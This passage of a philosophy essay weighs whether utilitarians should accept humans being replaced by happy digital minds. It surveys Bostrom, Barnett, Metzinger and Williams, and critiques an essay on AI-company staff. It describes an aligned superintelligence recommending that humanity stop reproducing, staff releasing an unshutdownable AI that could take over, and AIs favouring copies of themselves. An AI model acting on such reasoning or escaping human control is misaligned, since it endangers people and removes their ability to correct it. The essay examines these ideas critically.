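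Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Humans could still end up much richer than they are now, because Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to increase the world's wealth enormously. If total resources grew a millionfold, 0.01% of them would be a hundred times what humans have now. For a total utilitarian, the compromise is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything, so she should accept it if demanding everything would reduce her chance of success by more than one part in 10,000.

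A total utilitarian who was certain to get her way would still refuse the compromise, since 0.01% of a galaxy could support an enormous number of happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom support it partly because they are uncertain which moral theory is right, and partly because people who disagree have to live together. They admit that the compromise would be harder to maintain than to describe, since humans would depend on much faster and more numerous beings to honour it.

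### Would a utilitarian miss us?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, has argued that impartial utilitarians have no inherent reason to prefer a human future to an AI one. People who want to slow AI down often say that extinction would destroy nearly all the future's potential value, so reducing the risk even slightly is worth a long delay. Barnett thinks this is true of a giant asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind, but AIs that wiped us out could go on to fill the galaxy with their own. A utilitarian would need to know how well those AIs' lives went before concluding that this value was lost, and Barnett suspects that people who skip this question simply prefer their own species.

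He accepts that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs would be unconscious or unhappy. He concedes that being killed by AIs would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But he thinks concern for people alive now is a reason to go faster, because advanced AI might cure the diseases of old age. If a ten-year pause cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation. But if about 68 million people die each year, and AI could have saved them, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths.

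This calculation is biased towards AI, since it assumes that the cures would arrive at once and work for everyone. It also counts only people alive now. Barnett's more general claim is correct, because a utilitarian can't prefer humans just for being human. But he treats our ignorance about AIs as a reason to have no preference either way, and I think he overlooks that only one of the two possible mistakes can be corrected. If humans survive and later discover that AIs can be blissful, they can still create such AIs, but nobody will be left to fix the mistake if humans die out and the AIs feel nothing.

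### If only suffering counts

A strict negative utilitarian counts only suffering, so the bliss of machines gives her no reason to replace anyone, but she does have a reason to want no sentient beings at all.

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) objects to Karl Popper's proposal that we aim for the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Smart imagines a ruler with a weapon that can kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so by Popper's principle the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thinks this would obviously be wicked. He considers the reply that Popper also opposed tyranny, and that this "benevolent world-exploder" might be a tyrant. But Smart thinks the reason to oppose a kind tyrant is that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which can't happen if everyone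 is dead.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a machine reaching a gentler version of the same conclusion in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). (Anti-natalists think it is bad to come into existence, or wrong to have children.) The machine is a superintelligence that knows more about ethics than we do and fully respects our values. It discovers that living things suffer far more than they realise, because evolution gave them an "existence bias" that makes them cling to life whatever it is like. It also notices that we think helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a happy person happier. It concludes that it would be best if no more of us were born.

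Metzinger doesn't predict this or suggest that the machine would kill anyone. He says its claim about how much we suffer might be false, or the machine might help us make it false by changing our brains. But wild animals would still suffer. He also expects that people would declare war on such a machine, however good its arguments were.

Metzinger's machine is perfectly aligned, so solving alignment wouldn't rule out an AI that recommends ending humanity. The machine would be much less dangerous if it only advised people, because they could examine its evidence about suffering and reject its conclusion. Unlike Shiller, Metzinger wants a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, in case we fill the world with minds that suffer.

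Smart thought that ordinary utilitarians could escape his objection by counting the happiness in the lives destroyed. Simon Knutsson (2017) replies that they face an equally serious one. Suppose the Earth contains 100 units of happiness and 60 of suffering, and someone could kill everyone painlessly and replace them with beings who have 1,000 units of happiness and 200 of suffering. Happiness minus suffering would rise from 40 to 800, so a traditional utilitarian has to approve. A negative utilitarian would object because suffering would more than triple, though she would approve if nobody replaced the dead. Knutsson thinks it is worse to kill people to create happiness than to kill them to prevent suffering.

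Both kinds of utilitarian can say that in real life such a plan would almost certainly go wrong and leave survivors in misery. They can also follow Hare and support a firm rule against killing. But neither answer counts against a voluntary decline in the birth rate, which is all Shiller asks for.

### Williams and the human prejudice

One can also reject the demand to be impartial between species, as Bernard Williams did in a lecture on what he called "the human prejudice". According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he described his opponents' view as partly "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

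Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) explains and defends Williams's argument. Critics ask what justifies our special concern for humans. If we mention language or reason, Williams asks why those matter. One answer is that they matter to us, but being human matters to us too. The other is that they are better from the point of view of the universe, but Williams thinks the universe has no point of view. We can and should care about animals, but we do so as humans with human sympathies.

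Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, compares our bias against other species with racism and sexism. A utilitarian can add that pain is bad for whoever feels it, and that we can see this without imagining that the universe has opinions. Williams, replying to people who want to view suffering wholly impartially, thought that an observer who really felt all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and want to "annihilate the planet". Smart's ruler and Metzinger's machine come close to doing so.

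Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than us and decide that the universe would be better without us. He thinks we could resist out of loyalty to our species, much as a people might defend its culture against a power that wanted to absorb it. Singer answers in *Practical Ethics* that people ask "Whose side are you on?" to stop each other from asking what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could ever decide to remove humanity. But if removing humanity really were the only way to prevent much greater misery, he thinks we should side with the judge.

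Singer is right that loyalty has no bearing on whether the aliens are correct. But the people who met the aliens would have to judge whether they were fair-minded, and aliens who want humans gone are not a reliable source on their own fairness. A utilitarian could resist them for this reason alone, and could likewise resist an AI that recommended replacing humans with itself.

Grau claims only that being human can count morally, and leaves open when it counts and how much. This claim isn't enough to show that being human outweighs a trillion happy minds.

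### Loving humanity like a family

The forum post *It's OK to be biased towards humans* gives a simpler defence of favouring humanity: "I belong to it and so do my friends and family". A mother doesn't have to prove that her daughter is better than other children before reading her a bedtime story, and perhaps we don't have to prove that humans are better than machines before looking after humans first.

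Most utilitarians allow parents to favour their own children because children do better when parents do so. Singer goes further than most and has expressed admiration for Paul Farmer, a doctor who thought he lacked empathy because he cared more about his daughter than about a stranger's child. Few people share that admiration, which suggests that most of us think loving someone is itself a reason to favour them.

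But love of family has limits. A mother may feed her own child first, but she may not take all the food in the village while other children starve. If the comparison holds, humans could keep a generous share of the world and refuse to step aside, but they couldn't ignore sentient machines altogether. The comparison is also better at explaining why we should protect people we know than why there should be humans in the year 5000, whom we will never meet. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, people might also become closer to the AIs they work with every day than to strangers on the other side of the world.

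### Do only actual people count?

The philosopher Jan Narveson thought that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. On this view, we wrong nobody if we never create a blissful digital mind, because that mind never exists. If creating such minds would harm people who already exist, we ought not to do it.

This removes the third premise of the case for replacement, but Shulman and Bostrom describe its drawbacks. A strict version implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, since our choices affect who they will be. Most people find this hard to believe, and Shiller starts from the belief that we do have such a reason. Weaker versions give extra weight to people who already exist without ignoring everyone else. Others hold that we have strong reasons to avoid creating miserable minds but no reason to create happy ones.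 This last version seems the most attractive to me, and it would make people much more careful about building digital minds.

Even the strict view protects humanity less than it seems to. Once digital minds exist, their interests count like anyone else's, because they are actual beings. The view also permits extinction if everyone freely decides not to have children and nobody minds. On this view we have no duty to replace ourselves, but it doesn't follow that humanity ought to continue.

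### Utilitarians in AI companies

These arguments have begun to affect how people talk about the AI industry. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay in AI Frontiers (9 September 2026), warns that many people who develop AI lean towards total utilitarianism and might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines. Accelerationists want AIs to succeed us because AIs are more intelligent or better at surviving, but the essay argues that the utilitarians are more dangerous because they sound compassionate and have more influence.

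The essay cites Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior and the universe will be better for it. He estimates that another 5% or so accept it because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. These estimates are informal, and the essay mentions no survey behind them. It also treats everyone in the 10% as following utilitarian logic, but someone could think AIs morally superior because they would be more just or more honest.

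The rest of the essay's evidence about companies is mostly about personal connections, including marriages between senior Anthropic staff and founders of the effective altruism movement. The essay concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

AI Frontiers warns about a situation in which people have to choose. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of everything. Some utilitarians at an AI company think this will deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness, so they release a system that can take over. They don't want anyone to die, but they accept the risk. A total utilitarian who was confident in her estimates could plausibly reason this way, and the previous section's arguments about bad judgement under pressure are meant for people like her.

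But the essay conflates delegation with replacement. As evidence that utilitarians might give up on humanity, it cites Adelstein's case for delegation and Davidson's suggestion that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one. Adelstein wants AIs to decide because he thinks they would decide better, and he would let humans keep the solar system. Davidson compares an AI with a human dictator, as the essay acknowledges. Neither argument requires replacing humans. AI Frontiers could answer that once AIs are in control, nobody can guarantee that humans will survive. That is a good reason to fear irreversible delegation, but it applies equally whether or not the people handing over power are utilitarians.

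The essay recommends an alternative called Eigenism, on which each individual should care about others' welfare in proportion to how closely connected they are to that individual. A person would care most about their children, less about strangers, and perhaps a little about AIs. According to AI Frontiers, this view wouldn't support replacing humans.

The answer depends on the weights. Suppose you give each of eight billion strangers a weight of 0.01 and each digital mind a weight of 0.0001. If all of them are equally well off, 800 billion digital minds matter as much to you as all the strangers do, and with more than that you should start to favour the machines. To prevent this, Eigenists would have to give some beings no weight or limit the combined weight of a group. Another problem arises if AIs adopt the theory, as the essay proposes, because an AI might be more closely connected to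 a million copies of itself than to any human.

AI Frontiers also suggests that once AI research is more automated, the US government could block the influence of "utilitarian insider threats". Utilitarians can reply that most people rejecting a view doesn't make it false, though they should agree that a few employees shouldn't risk everyone's lives. It would be safer to regulate what employees can do than what they believe. A rule that no single team can release a system that people couldn't shut down would stop an accelerationist or a careless engineer as well as a reckless utilitarian.
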